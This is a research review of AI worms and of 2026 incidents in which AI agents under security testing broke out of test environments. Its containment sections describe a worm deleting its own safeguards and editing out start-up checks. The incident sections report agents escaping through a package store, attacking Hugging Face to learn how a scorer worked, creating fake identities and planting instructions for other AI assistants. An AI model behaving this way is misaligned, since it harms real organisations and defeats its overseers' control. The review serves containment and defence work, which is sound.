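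The rule is useful for comparing defences, but the simulated population was unusually easy to infect. All the agents ran the same model, so one picture worked on all of them, and they were paired at random, so any agent could soon meet any other. Real agents use different models and mostly communicate with a limited set of contacts. The study is a good early demonstration of how fast an infection could spread among identical, randomly paired agents, but it is not a reliable basis for predicting the speed of a real outbreak.

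Palisade's public simulator models spread between machines, and its best-known projection is about 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Starting from one copy, the number would have to double about every 53 minutes. In Palisade's chain from Canada to India, three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The projection is therefore close to what would happen if every copy kept up that pace, never failed, and always had another suitable target.

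Palisade's own success rates give much smaller numbers. If every attempt takes 54 minutes, whether or not it succeeds, and each copy makes one attempt at a time, twelve hours allow about 13 attempts. At the 9% rate that Palisade measured for the second hop, one copy would become about three. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% rate it would become about 41, and even at Opus 4.6's 81% it would become about 2,240. Copies that attacked several targets at once, or gave up quickly on hopeless ones, would spread faster.

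They would also need 13,000 suitable machines. Palisade provided such machines for its tests, but outside the laboratory a worm would have to find them among many it could not use.

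## How a test network keeps a worm inside

The Toronto worm became administrator of about 23 of the 33 machines in its test network. An administrator can switch off a firewall, stop a monitoring program and delete its logs, so nothing installed on those machines could reliably contain the worm. Guan and colleagues therefore required all containment software in the laboratory to run where the tested agent had no authority. They put it on the servers that hosted the virtual machines, because the worm had no rights on those servers even when it fully controlled a virtual machine.

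The worm disabled safeguards in its own code, but the network blocks on the servers held throughout. The researchers had put a list of forbidden addresses in the code as an extra precaution, to keep the worm away from machines such as those used for monitoring. Several times the worm found the list and deleted the address it was about to attack. Each copy also checked at start-up that it was running inside a virtual machine. On two operating systems this check failed by mistake, and new copies shut down. In several cases the parent copy read the error message, removed the check from the new copy's code and started it again.

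The researchers had built the worm to work around faults that stopped it from spreading. It treated its safeguards as faults of this kind, although nobody had told it to get around them. The rule is therefore needed even for a model that shows no sign of trying to escape.

### Why virtual machines and not containers

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can get out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. To reach the server, the worm would have needed a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Guan and colleagues also rejected access rules inside the operating system, which run at the same level of authority as the program they restrict, and network filters alone, which do not protect memory or devices.

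*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, runs each test in a temporary container and resets it afterwards. This keeps one test from affecting the next and protects the host from ordinary damage, but a container is a weaker barrier against a program built to gain administrator rights.

The Toronto team did not use the strictest kind of virtual machine either. Cloud companies often run strangers' programs on virtual machine software that simulates very few devices, because each simulated device adds code that may contain a flaw. The team needed Windows machines, GPUs and write-protected folders, which that software could not provide. The GPUs weakened the isolation most, because they gave a virtual machine direct access to real hardware. The main runs had no GPUs attached, so this risk arose only in the smaller experiment on installing the model.

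Guan and colleagues point out that their worm was skilled at attacking applications and operating systems, not hypervisors. That was probably a fair assumption for a small model from 2025, but would be a poor one for stronger agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since escaped from both containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and faulty settings.

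### Between the worm and the Internet

Guan and colleagues describe four layers of containment on top of the virtual machines. One was a firewall on the servers that refused all traffic unless a rule allowed it, so the researchers did not have to foresee every method of communication the worm might try. The firewall let the machines of one imitation company reach each other, but not those of the other 14 companies running at the same time. But it had to allow web requests, and it had to let the worm reach five services on the server, including the clock, the logging database and the language model.

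The web requests went to a store of pages and packages that the researchers had saved beforehand, which returned an ordinary error for everything else. A worm often has to download software before it can start a copy on a new machine, so with no Internet at all, many copies would have failed for a reason that would not apply in a real company. No setting on the worm's own machine would let it bypass the store, but the store is itself a program that the worm can attack. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, notes that agents in an OpenAI test in July 2026 reportedly got out through an unknown flaw in a similar package store.

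Another block stopped the servers from opening their own connections to the Internet, in case the store tried to contact a real website or the service that looks up web addresses passed a query outside. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that if an operator accidentally deleted the rule that sends web requests to the store, the requests would take the server's normal route and the firewall would let them pass. The worm would have to take over the server before it could delete this rule.

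The fourth layer was a launch check, which guarded against the researchers' own mistakes, such as starting the worm on a laptop. Before it ran, each copy had to get a permit from a service on the server, which refused any request from outside the test network's addresses. The check could not stop a thief who removed it from the code. Two of its three tests also ran inside the worm, which allowed the worm to remove one of them.

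A program on the server continuously checked that all the containment rules were in place. If one was missing, the permit service refused new launches until somebody restored the rule, though copies already running would presumably continue. Another program checked the rule for web requests every 60 seconds and restored it if necessary. These checks guarded against accidental changes during a week-long run, but the web request rule could still be missing for up to a minute.

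Guan and colleagues call the four layers independent, which is somewhat overstated. The launch check does not contain a worm that repeatedly attempts to escape, and they report that no single layer was enough to stop web traffic. But the design followed their rule where it mattered most, and they observed no escape.

### What the design left open

In a review after the experiments, the team found a minor flaw in the firewall. One rule judged incoming data by the sender's stated address, which a sender can forge, instead of the connection it arrived on. A copy of the worm with administrator rights could have sent data to some services on the server without permission. It would not have received replies, so it could not have opened an ordinary connection. A small change to the rule fixes this.

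The flaw was not dangerous in itself, but it was present in every reported run. The automatic checks probably missed it because they tested for changes to the intended rules, and the intended rule was itself wrong.

The larger remaining risks were an undiscovered flaw in the hypervisor, the direct access to GPUs, the private network between the servers, and the few services the worm had to be able to reach. Most of the containment depended on the servers. If the worm had broken out of a virtual machine and taken over its server, it could have changed the firewall there and stopped the checks.

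Airlock is meant to remove that dependence. Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, put the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and use processor features to isolate the two from each other and from the host. All the agent's files and network traffic pass through the supervisor, which applies the rules, holds the passwords and keeps the log. An agent that took over its own virtual machine, or even the host, could not change the rules.

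In tests on a development board, Airlock reduced file performance by less than 15% but cut network throughput by 51–70%. That slowdown would probably matter little for a worm that needs five days to infect half a network. But Airlock is a prototype, and its designers do not claim that it blocks every hidden channel between an agent and a compromised host. It also cannot detect harmful actions that the rules permit.

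### A record the worm cannot edit

A worm that can change its own code can also corrupt the evidence. Each copy of the Toronto worm sent its plans, commands and results to a central database, but the program that sent them was part of the worm. So Guan and colleagues also inspected every machine separately after each run. They looked for back doors and for traces of copies that had started and later stopped.

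This method was sound for a worm with no instructions to hide, but the traces were on machines the worm controlled, and a stealthier worm could have deleted them. Evidence collected from outside the agent's machine is harder to corrupt. In *AgentCanary*, the sandbox records which programs each tool call starts, which files it changes and which connections it opens, so evaluators don't have to trust the agent's own account. Airlock also registers its log with an outside service that accepts only additions, so any later change to an earlier entry would be detectable.

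Zhang and colleagues also measured effects in the AgentWorm tests. Each payload left a different file on the host when it ran, which proved that the agent had executed it. They searched each agent's instructions for keywords to detect the worm's text. The search could mistake a note warning against the worm for an infection, but an agent with only such a note would have failed the other two tests, which checked whether it ran the payload and sent the worm on.

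### What prompt worms need

A prompt worm can spread without escaping its sandbox because it travels in messages that the agent has permission to send. Even a perfect virtual machine would not contain it if the agent inside had a live Slack account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states more generally that a sandbox works only if it controls every relevant effect. For example, the agent platform IronClaw sandboxes a tool if the agent calls it directly, but not if the call goes through a separate tool server.

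Messages are the most obvious effect to control. In the AgentWorm tests, the agents ran on the researchers' own private network and could reach each other only through the relay program. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that the Morris II researchers did not test the worm on a publicly available assistant.

Zhang and colleagues used artificial agents and no real user data, while Cohen and colleagues used real people's emails, from one author's account and from the Enron archive. A worm that collects contact details is safer to test on invented ones, and a unique invented address makes any leak easy to trace. But invented emails may be less varied than real ones, which could change how often the assistant retrieves the worm. The Enron archive was a reasonable compromise because it was already public.

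Shared add-ons need the same care. If the AgentWorm researchers had published their harmful skills on ClawHub instead of preinstalling them, strangers could have installed them too. Preinstalling was clearly the right precaution, but it meant the researchers could not learn whether ClawHub's malware scan would have caught the skills. Researchers could test that safely on a private copy of the marketplace with the same scanner.

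Calls to a language model are harder to keep inside the test network. The commercial models that Cohen and colleagues tested ran on their providers' servers, so every request sent the worm's text outside the laboratory. This does not infect anybody if the provider only returns text, but it requires an open connection to the outside, and the provider may store the text or close the researchers' account. Zhang and colleagues describe an isolated network but do not say where their five models ran.

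The Toronto team avoided the problem by running an open-weight model on its own GPUs. A program on the server forwarded requests from the virtual machines to the model and returned only text. A laboratory that has to test a commercial model could use a similar program that connects to one provider and keeps the access key away from the agents. The researchers would also have to switch off any of the provider's tools, such as web search.

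A worm could also escape through the researchers' own AI assistants. Guan and colleagues used a language model to classify their worm's failures from its command history. If researchers did this with transcripts of a prompt worm, the model would read the prompt that carries the infection. A model without tools could at worst give a wrong answer, but an assistant that can send email could become infected and spread the worm outside the test network.

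### Isolation and realism

Guan and colleagues write that a worm test has to balance security, realism and speed, and that they built their own laboratory because none existed for this purpose. Using a store of saved web content made the test more secure but less realistic, because the worm could download only what the researchers had expected it to need. It may therefore have failed at times when it would have succeeded on the real Internet.

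The imitation also had faults. On one machine, the worm started a container that did not recognise the laboratory's security certificate, so its encrypted downloads failed. The worm worked out the cause and found another way to get the software. The researchers had not meant to test this, and they later corrected the set-up. A less capable worm would have failed there, and the researchers might have taken that as evidence that it was weak. Isolation can also make a test impossible, as when Hermes blocked the private web addresses used in the AgentWorm laboratory.

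Researchers lack a good way to measure such differences. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a survey of agent security that lists measuring a sandbox's realism as an open problem. For now, researchers can only list the differences and judge which way each one skews the result. For example, a worm looks weaker than it is when downloads are missing and stronger when defenders are missing.

Isolation explains only part of the difference between test networks and real ones. Researchers could have contained the Toronto worm without putting a weakness on every machine or leaving the network undefended. A closed network can include well-maintained machines, security software and staff who respond to alarms, and a closed group chat can include people and plenty of ordinary conversation. Researchers could therefore make their tests much more realistic before they had any reason to connect them to live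 systems.

### A test plan for ten agents

Suppose an office has ten AI agents that share a chat channel. A team wants to know whether a prompt worm would spread among them by direct message, and whether it would still spread if a person had to approve every change to an agent's standing instructions. The table sets out a plan, with each step based on either a source or an inference from the experiments above.

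| Part | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Writes down the aim and scope | Siddik |
| Question | Uses a payload that only creates a marker file | Inference; Zhang and colleagues used marker files |
| Boundary | Lists all tools, passwords and routes out, and tests each route before the run | Siddik |
| Boundary | Gives each agent a virtual machine and blocks traffic from the server | Guan and colleagues |
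| Boundary | Uses a private relay, invented data and preinstalled add-ons | Zhang and colleagues, except that invented emails are an inference |
| Boundary | Sends model requests through one forwarder that holds the access key | Inference |
| Stop conditions | Decides in advance who can pause the test and who must notify outsiders | Siddik |
| Stop conditions | Halts every machine if data heads for an unlisted address, a marker appears outside the test, recording fails or two hours pass | Inference |
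| Independent record | Keeps the network traffic and transcripts | Siddik |
| Independent record | Compares each agent's files with clean copies, from outside its machine | Inference |
| Clean-up | Resets the whole environment before each run | Zhang and colleagues |
| Clean-up | Runs the restored network once without the worm and looks for markers | Inference |
| Outside review | Has the containment reviewed independently of the research | Guan and colleagues |
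| Outside review | Completes that review before the first run | Inference |

How many runs the team needs depends on the question. The simplest measure of spread is the number of agents that the first infected agent infects directly. In these runs, the relay should hold back messages from newly infected agents so they do not compete for the same targets. If the first agent has a one-in-six chance of infecting each of the other nine, the reproduction number is 9 × 1/6 = 1.5. If the infections are independent, the average over 20 runs would usually fall between about 1.0 and 2.0, which is barely enough to show that an outbreak would grow. With 40 runs, the range narrows to about 1.15 to 1.85. The team would need separate runs for later hops, because AgentWorm's direct messages weakened with each hop.

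The routes out of the network need testing because its written description may be wrong. Siddik mentions tests at Anthropic in which the prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live Internet access.

The team should halt the machines from the server rather than send the agents an order to stop. The stop packet at Xerox worked because the worm's segments still obeyed it. An infected agent might not obey, and the Toronto worm edited its own restrictions.

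Clean-up should also start from the server. In the Toronto run with the leaked passwords, the researchers tried to stop the worm's processes after 80 hours but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. In two other runs, the worm set up machines to restart its copies automatically. Deleting whole virtual machines avoids both problems. In a prompt-worm test, the team must also clear the relay's message history and any shared documents, where the worm's text could remain until the next run. The run without the worm then shows whether the team missed anything that still spreads.

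The outside reviewer should inspect the firewall rules and test the routes, not just read a summary of the design. The Toronto team found the flaw in its firewall only after the experiments, when the worm had completed 15 week-long runs behind it.

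## How tests reached real systems in 2026

The Toronto worm never left its test network, but between April and July 2026, AI agents in other tests attacked real organisations. They were taking ordinary security evaluations, in which an agent has to break into a target the testers have prepared. To measure each model's full ability, the testers had switched off the filters that normally stop it from doing such work, so they relied on the test environment to protect everyone else.

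### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated container with no direct Internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents shared one login to the store, and the store could fetch files from outside. The agents began leaving each other notes there, and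 these grew into a message board. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the Internet.

Weeks earlier, by 26 May, agents in training runs had already reached the Internet through the store, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it went down, and the next day responders found that agents had become its administrators. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login and reported the flaw to JFrog. It resumed its security tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents reached the Internet again.

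Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time that the message board was significant.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, gained administrator rights over part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, agents in other test runs got deep into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

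Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after connecting its agents to the attack and ten days after the attack began.

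OpenAI also let in outside investigators. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

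OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built a transcript check. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

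METR's explanation is the better supported of the two because it draws on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". It also did not investigate the incidents in training or OpenAI's response, so the account of the early warnings comes only from OpenAI.

### The tests at Irregular

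OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations and used test environments from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers.

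Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without Internet access, but the connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

In four of the runs, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the made-up company, found the real website and broke into it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

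In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, through which the model got access keys to more of the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong on the real Internet. It then concluded, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, that everything around it was staged.

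In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had received false information about their surroundings. That view is reasonable for most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 poorly. In two of its four runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four.

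The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not notice them until 23 July. It stopped all its security tests that day, notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July, a week after discovering the incidents and about three months after the first one. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

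Other developers had similar cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes one that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. OpenAI's models had also received Internet access by mistake in an Irregular test, and broke into a real website with the same name as the made-up target. Semafor reports that Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. Irregular later published its own findings but, according to The Record, did not give the total number of incidents.

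The companies have not fully explained why the connection was open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the access unintentional, and Anthropic writes that neither company knew about it. But a source told Axios that the environments had Internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. By that account, the access was intentional, and the companies misunderstood each other about how to use it.

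### Open Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents Internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks and to use the Internet to download tools. OpenAI, whose model was among those tested, writes that the prompt listed the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not explain how the agents could use the open Internet.

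Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

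Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The 21% therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start behaving like this without help.

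On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was by far the fastest response of the three organisations, but it depended on the traffic being unusual. The monitoring had not detected the agent's behaviour towards people, so an agent that used ordinary connections might have continued for much longer.

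AISI informed GitHub and the users whom the agents had contacted, then published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. At that point, it did not yet know when the agents had understood that their actions were real. On 23 October, AISI published a separate examination of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

### Testing the same behaviour in simulation

The attempt on the open-source project was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that victims will later install. AISI has since studied such attacks without a live network. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes AISI's work with an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Every tool call was simulated, so if the agent wrote to a maintainer, for example, it could receive an invented answer, but no real person would receive the message.

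AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Socket, Astra also created fake identities, as Mythos 5 had done on the live Internet.

OpenAI's own testing suggested the opposite. Socket quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. This result and the earlier one come from different tests, so both may be correct, and a developer with only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

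AISI can repeat a simulated test as often as it likes, and an agent in one run cannot leave anything on a public website for the agent in the next. But a model may notice that the replies are invented. This could make the measured rate too low, if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or too high, if it decides that nobody can get hurt, as Mythos 5 did before it published its PyPI package. Comparing models is therefore more informative than looking at the rate for any one of them, although models may also differ in how readily they recognise a simulation.

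### Whether any of these cases was a worm

None of these incidents involved a worm. A worm has to start a copy of itself on the machine it enters and continue from there. OpenAI's agents took control of many machines at Hugging Face, but they sent their commands from outside, and OpenAI's report does not describe any copy of an agent running on those machines. The PyPI package reached 15 systems because people or automatic scanners downloaded it, and Anthropic does not describe the package spreading itself.

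The Hugging Face attack shared several features with a host worm. The agents moved from one machine to the next without human direction, adapted when an approach failed, and pooled the access keys they found, as the copies of the Toronto worm did. Later agents also built on the work of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to become administrators again.

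The message board resembled a prompt worm in that agents that read it abandoned their own tasks and joined in. But these agents wrote new messages, whereas a prompt worm spreads by having each reader copy the same instruction. At AISI, later agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left in public, which is one step of a prompt worm. AISI also found that an agent had planted instructions where other people's AI assistants might read and obey them. If those instructions had told the assistants to pass them on, this would have been an attempt to spread a prompt worm on the live Internet.

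### What went wrong

A wrong setting explains most of what happened at Irregular. Someone could have found the open connection before the first run by trying to load a public website from inside the test environment. It is less clear whose job that was, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular provided the environment. Anthropic says it is making corrections as if it were solely responsible. That is sensible, since each company could otherwise assume the other had checked.

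The same check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which had no direct connection to the Internet. OpenAI's package store could fetch files from outside, whereas the Toronto team's held only saved copies. Once the agents had taken over OpenAI's store, they could reach the barrier between them and the Internet. Guan and colleagues had required all their containment to be out of reach of the agents inside it.

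AISI's settings worked as intended, but they allowed much more than the task required. AISI could have used a store of saved tools, like the Toronto team's, instead of the open connection. AISI writes that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse in two of the cases. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Faulty prompts at AISI also led some agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. Removing such tasks would probably reduce the problem but would not end it, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed within the rules.

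Detection was late in all three organisations, but for different reasons.

| Organisation | First known attack | Noticed by testers | Made public | How the testers found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then a comparison of stolen keys |
| Anthropic (Irregular) | April | 23–24 July | 30 July | A review of old transcripts |
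| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | An alert about unusual network traffic |

Anthropic had the evidence in its transcripts for about three months before anyone looked for it, so automatic monitoring would have helped a great deal. OpenAI's alarms worked, but the staff who answered the one on 27 June let the test continue even though they had correctly identified what the agents were doing. Without a rule about when to stop, another alarm might have made no difference.

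### Changes since July

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. As of its August report, OpenAI still had the test disabled and was deciding separately whether to restart each type of work. For models as capable as Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls for safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model during development as well as before release.

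OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it has removed Artifactory from the test environment. It is also extending a monitoring system that examines agents' written reasoning and actions. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, because staff had already confirmed that the alarm was real.

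OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the harness and instructions of its public products. This is more reassuring for customers than for testers, who leave out such safeguards to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

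Anthropic said in July that it would expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts and check its contractors more rigorously. At the end of August it was still analysing the Irregular incidents and the one at AISI, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents, as OpenAI did.

Irregular and AISI now handle Internet access differently. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut it off entirely for the models it tests. AISI still allows it, but staff now have to justify it for each test, and AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Some of this work was still unfinished when AISI published an update on 1 October. Irregular's approach is safer but makes tests less realistic than AISI's. Under AISI's approach, each permitted connection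 has to withstand an agent looking for a way through, and OpenAI's package store was a permitted connection.

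## Which defences exist and whether they are used

The claim that no defence against AI worms exists can mean three things: nobody knows of a measure that works, a measure stops the worms researchers have tried but fails once an attacker adapts to it, or a measure works but hardly anyone has switched it on. These situations call for different responses, since more research does not help people who have left an existing protection off.

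The scanner in Hermes Agent, which has more than 65 rules, blocked every original AgentWorm payload but none of the three that Zhang and colleagues rewrote to evade it. A test that used only the original payloads would not have revealed this weakness.

### Detecting a prompt that copies itself

A prompt worm has to reproduce its instructions, so an infected assistant's writing should resemble what it has just read. The version of the Morris II study that Cohen and colleagues published at ACM CCS in 2025 describes a detector, the Virtual Donkey, based on this idea. It compares each draft with the emails the assistant retrieved and raises an alarm if the two share too much text. Cohen and colleagues report that it flagged every worm and only 1.5% of harmless drafts, and that it still worked with unfamiliar jailbreaking commands, a different collection of emails and worms with other payloads.

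At that rate, an office whose assistants write 1,000 harmless emails a day would get about 15 false alarms a day. That may be tolerable if somebody only has to glance at each flagged draft. A worm can be unfamiliar to a detector without being designed to evade it, so these results do not show how well the Virtual Donkey would work against an attacker who had studied it.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a later public version of the detector, by checking what the copied text made other assistants do. Xiao planted a harmless instruction among an email assistant's saved messages. The instruction was to add seven to the ticket number in the incoming email, write the result on a separate line and pass the procedure on. Each later assistant received a new ticket number, so it could not get the right answer by copying an earlier answer. Xiao counted an output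 as infectious only if the next two assistants both carried out the procedure.

With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 versions of the instruction produced an infectious output, and DonkeyRail missed eight of the 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, or 36%. Nearly all of these false alarms occurred when the user had asked the assistant to quote a message or reuse a template. Such tasks made up half of the test, so the 36% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate for ordinary office email. Xiao then raised the alarm threshold until DonkeyRail flagged none of a separate set of legitimate replies. At that setting, it caught only one of the 19 infectious outputs and still flagged 15 of the 192 legitimate replies.

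The detector's original test set helps explain the difference. It labelled an output as infected if the output contained a fixed role-play phrase from the worm, so both the labels and the detector measured whether text had been copied, not whether the copy still worked. Xiao also found a calculation error in the published error rates for all 21 versions of the classifier, but correcting it only lowers the false alarm rate for the version tested here from 2.2% to 1.9%.

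Xiao fixed all 72 versions of the instruction in advance and did not adjust them to the detector. An attacker who adjusted them would probably evade it more often.

None of the 72 versions worked on GPT-6.1 Sol, the other model in the test. For this instruction, the choice of model protected the assistants better than the detector did. However, a real attacker could rewrite the instruction for Sol after it failed, which Xiao did not do.

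### Labels and warnings

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling the messages that agents send each other. The harness adds a note to each message stating that it came from another agent, so that the receiving model does not mistake it for a request from the user. They reported that labelling substantially reduced infections when combined with other safeguards, though its effect depends on the receiving model using the label.

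Warnings in an agent's standing instructions have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested three that OpenClaw users already share. The mildest advises general caution with links and untrusted content. The next adds that text from web pages and other people's messages is data and never an instruction. The strictest also forbids the agent to change its own files on instructions from a message, web page or skill. The researchers ran 180 trials of each warning, split equally among four models. The table shows how often the worm completed all three of its stages.

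| Warning | Web page | Shared skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Do not change own files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The strictest warning clearly helped, but it still failed more than a third of the time, even though it named the exact action the worm depends on. In the failed trials, the model typically found the warning and the worm's text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the worm's text because its steps were more specific. Zhang and colleagues assume elsewhere that an agent meets five others in each round of contact. If the worm succeeds 37% of the time, each infected agent would then infect an average of 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 others, so an outbreak would grow.

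The success rate for skills rose from 65% to 75% when the second warning was added to the first. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation, but each figure comes from only 60 trials, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Restricting commands and isolating tools

OpenClaw also has controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. An agent's owner can limit it to a short list of permitted commands or block commands altogether. The owner can also turn on a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary container. Zhang and colleagues tested these controls on the same four models, with 180 trials for each configuration.

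| Setting | Wrote the worm into its file | Ran the payload | Sent the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Commands restricted | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox on | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands reduced the worm's success to zero by the study's main measure, which requires all three events. But the worm kept spreading almost as well as before, because an OpenClaw agent edits its files and sends messages without using the command tool. Nearly every infected agent could now pass on the worm without running a harmful command. An owner who saw that no such command had run might wrongly conclude that the agent was not infected.

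The sandbox stopped the infection even though an agent could still agree to add the worm to AGENTS.md. The change went into the container, and OpenClaw discarded it when the session ended, so the next session loaded the original file. Zhang and colleagues argue that this follows from the design whatever the model does, so they needed only enough trials to confirm that the mechanism worked.

That is convincing evidence for a worm that has to save itself in AGENTS.md, but weaker evidence for worms that spread without saving anything, and Zhang and colleagues did not redesign theirs to do so. Zha and Wang tried something close to this on one of their three platforms. Turning off file writing stopped their worm from persisting but not from spreading through messages, and turning off messaging did the reverse. Removing both permissions stopped the worm completely but also kept the agent from doing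 its normal work.

Isolation also makes agents less useful, an effect Zhang and colleagues did not measure. An agent whose file changes disappear after each session cannot keep legitimate updates to its own instructions, and a personal agent that cannot save work on its owner's computer is much less useful. An owner could presumably allow lasting changes to a work folder while protecting the standing instructions, but the tests did not use that setting.

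### What OpenClaw users had switched on

To find out whether people use these controls, Zhang and colleagues collected all the OpenClaw settings files publicly indexed on GitHub on 27 April 2026. They found 104 files in 88 projects: 49 templates, 36 backups of settings that people had used, 14 active deployments and five files in other formats. After they removed duplicates and files that a program could not read, 82 remained.

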